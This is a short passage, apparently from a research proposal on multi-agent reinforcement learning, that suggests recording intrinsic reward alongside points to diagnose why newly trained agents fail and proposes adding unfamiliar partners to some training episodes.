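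Recording intrinsic reward as well as points would help identify the cause of a failure. If new agents collect plenty of intrinsic reward but few points, the evolved reward no longer tracks fitness. If they collect little of either and improve with more training, the problem is probably their policies. If an agent does well with one kind of partner and badly with another in the same game, the difference comes from the partners. Adding unfamiliar partners to 1% and then 10% of episodes in the original evolutionary runs would show how much variety is necessary for selection to produce a reward that works with them.
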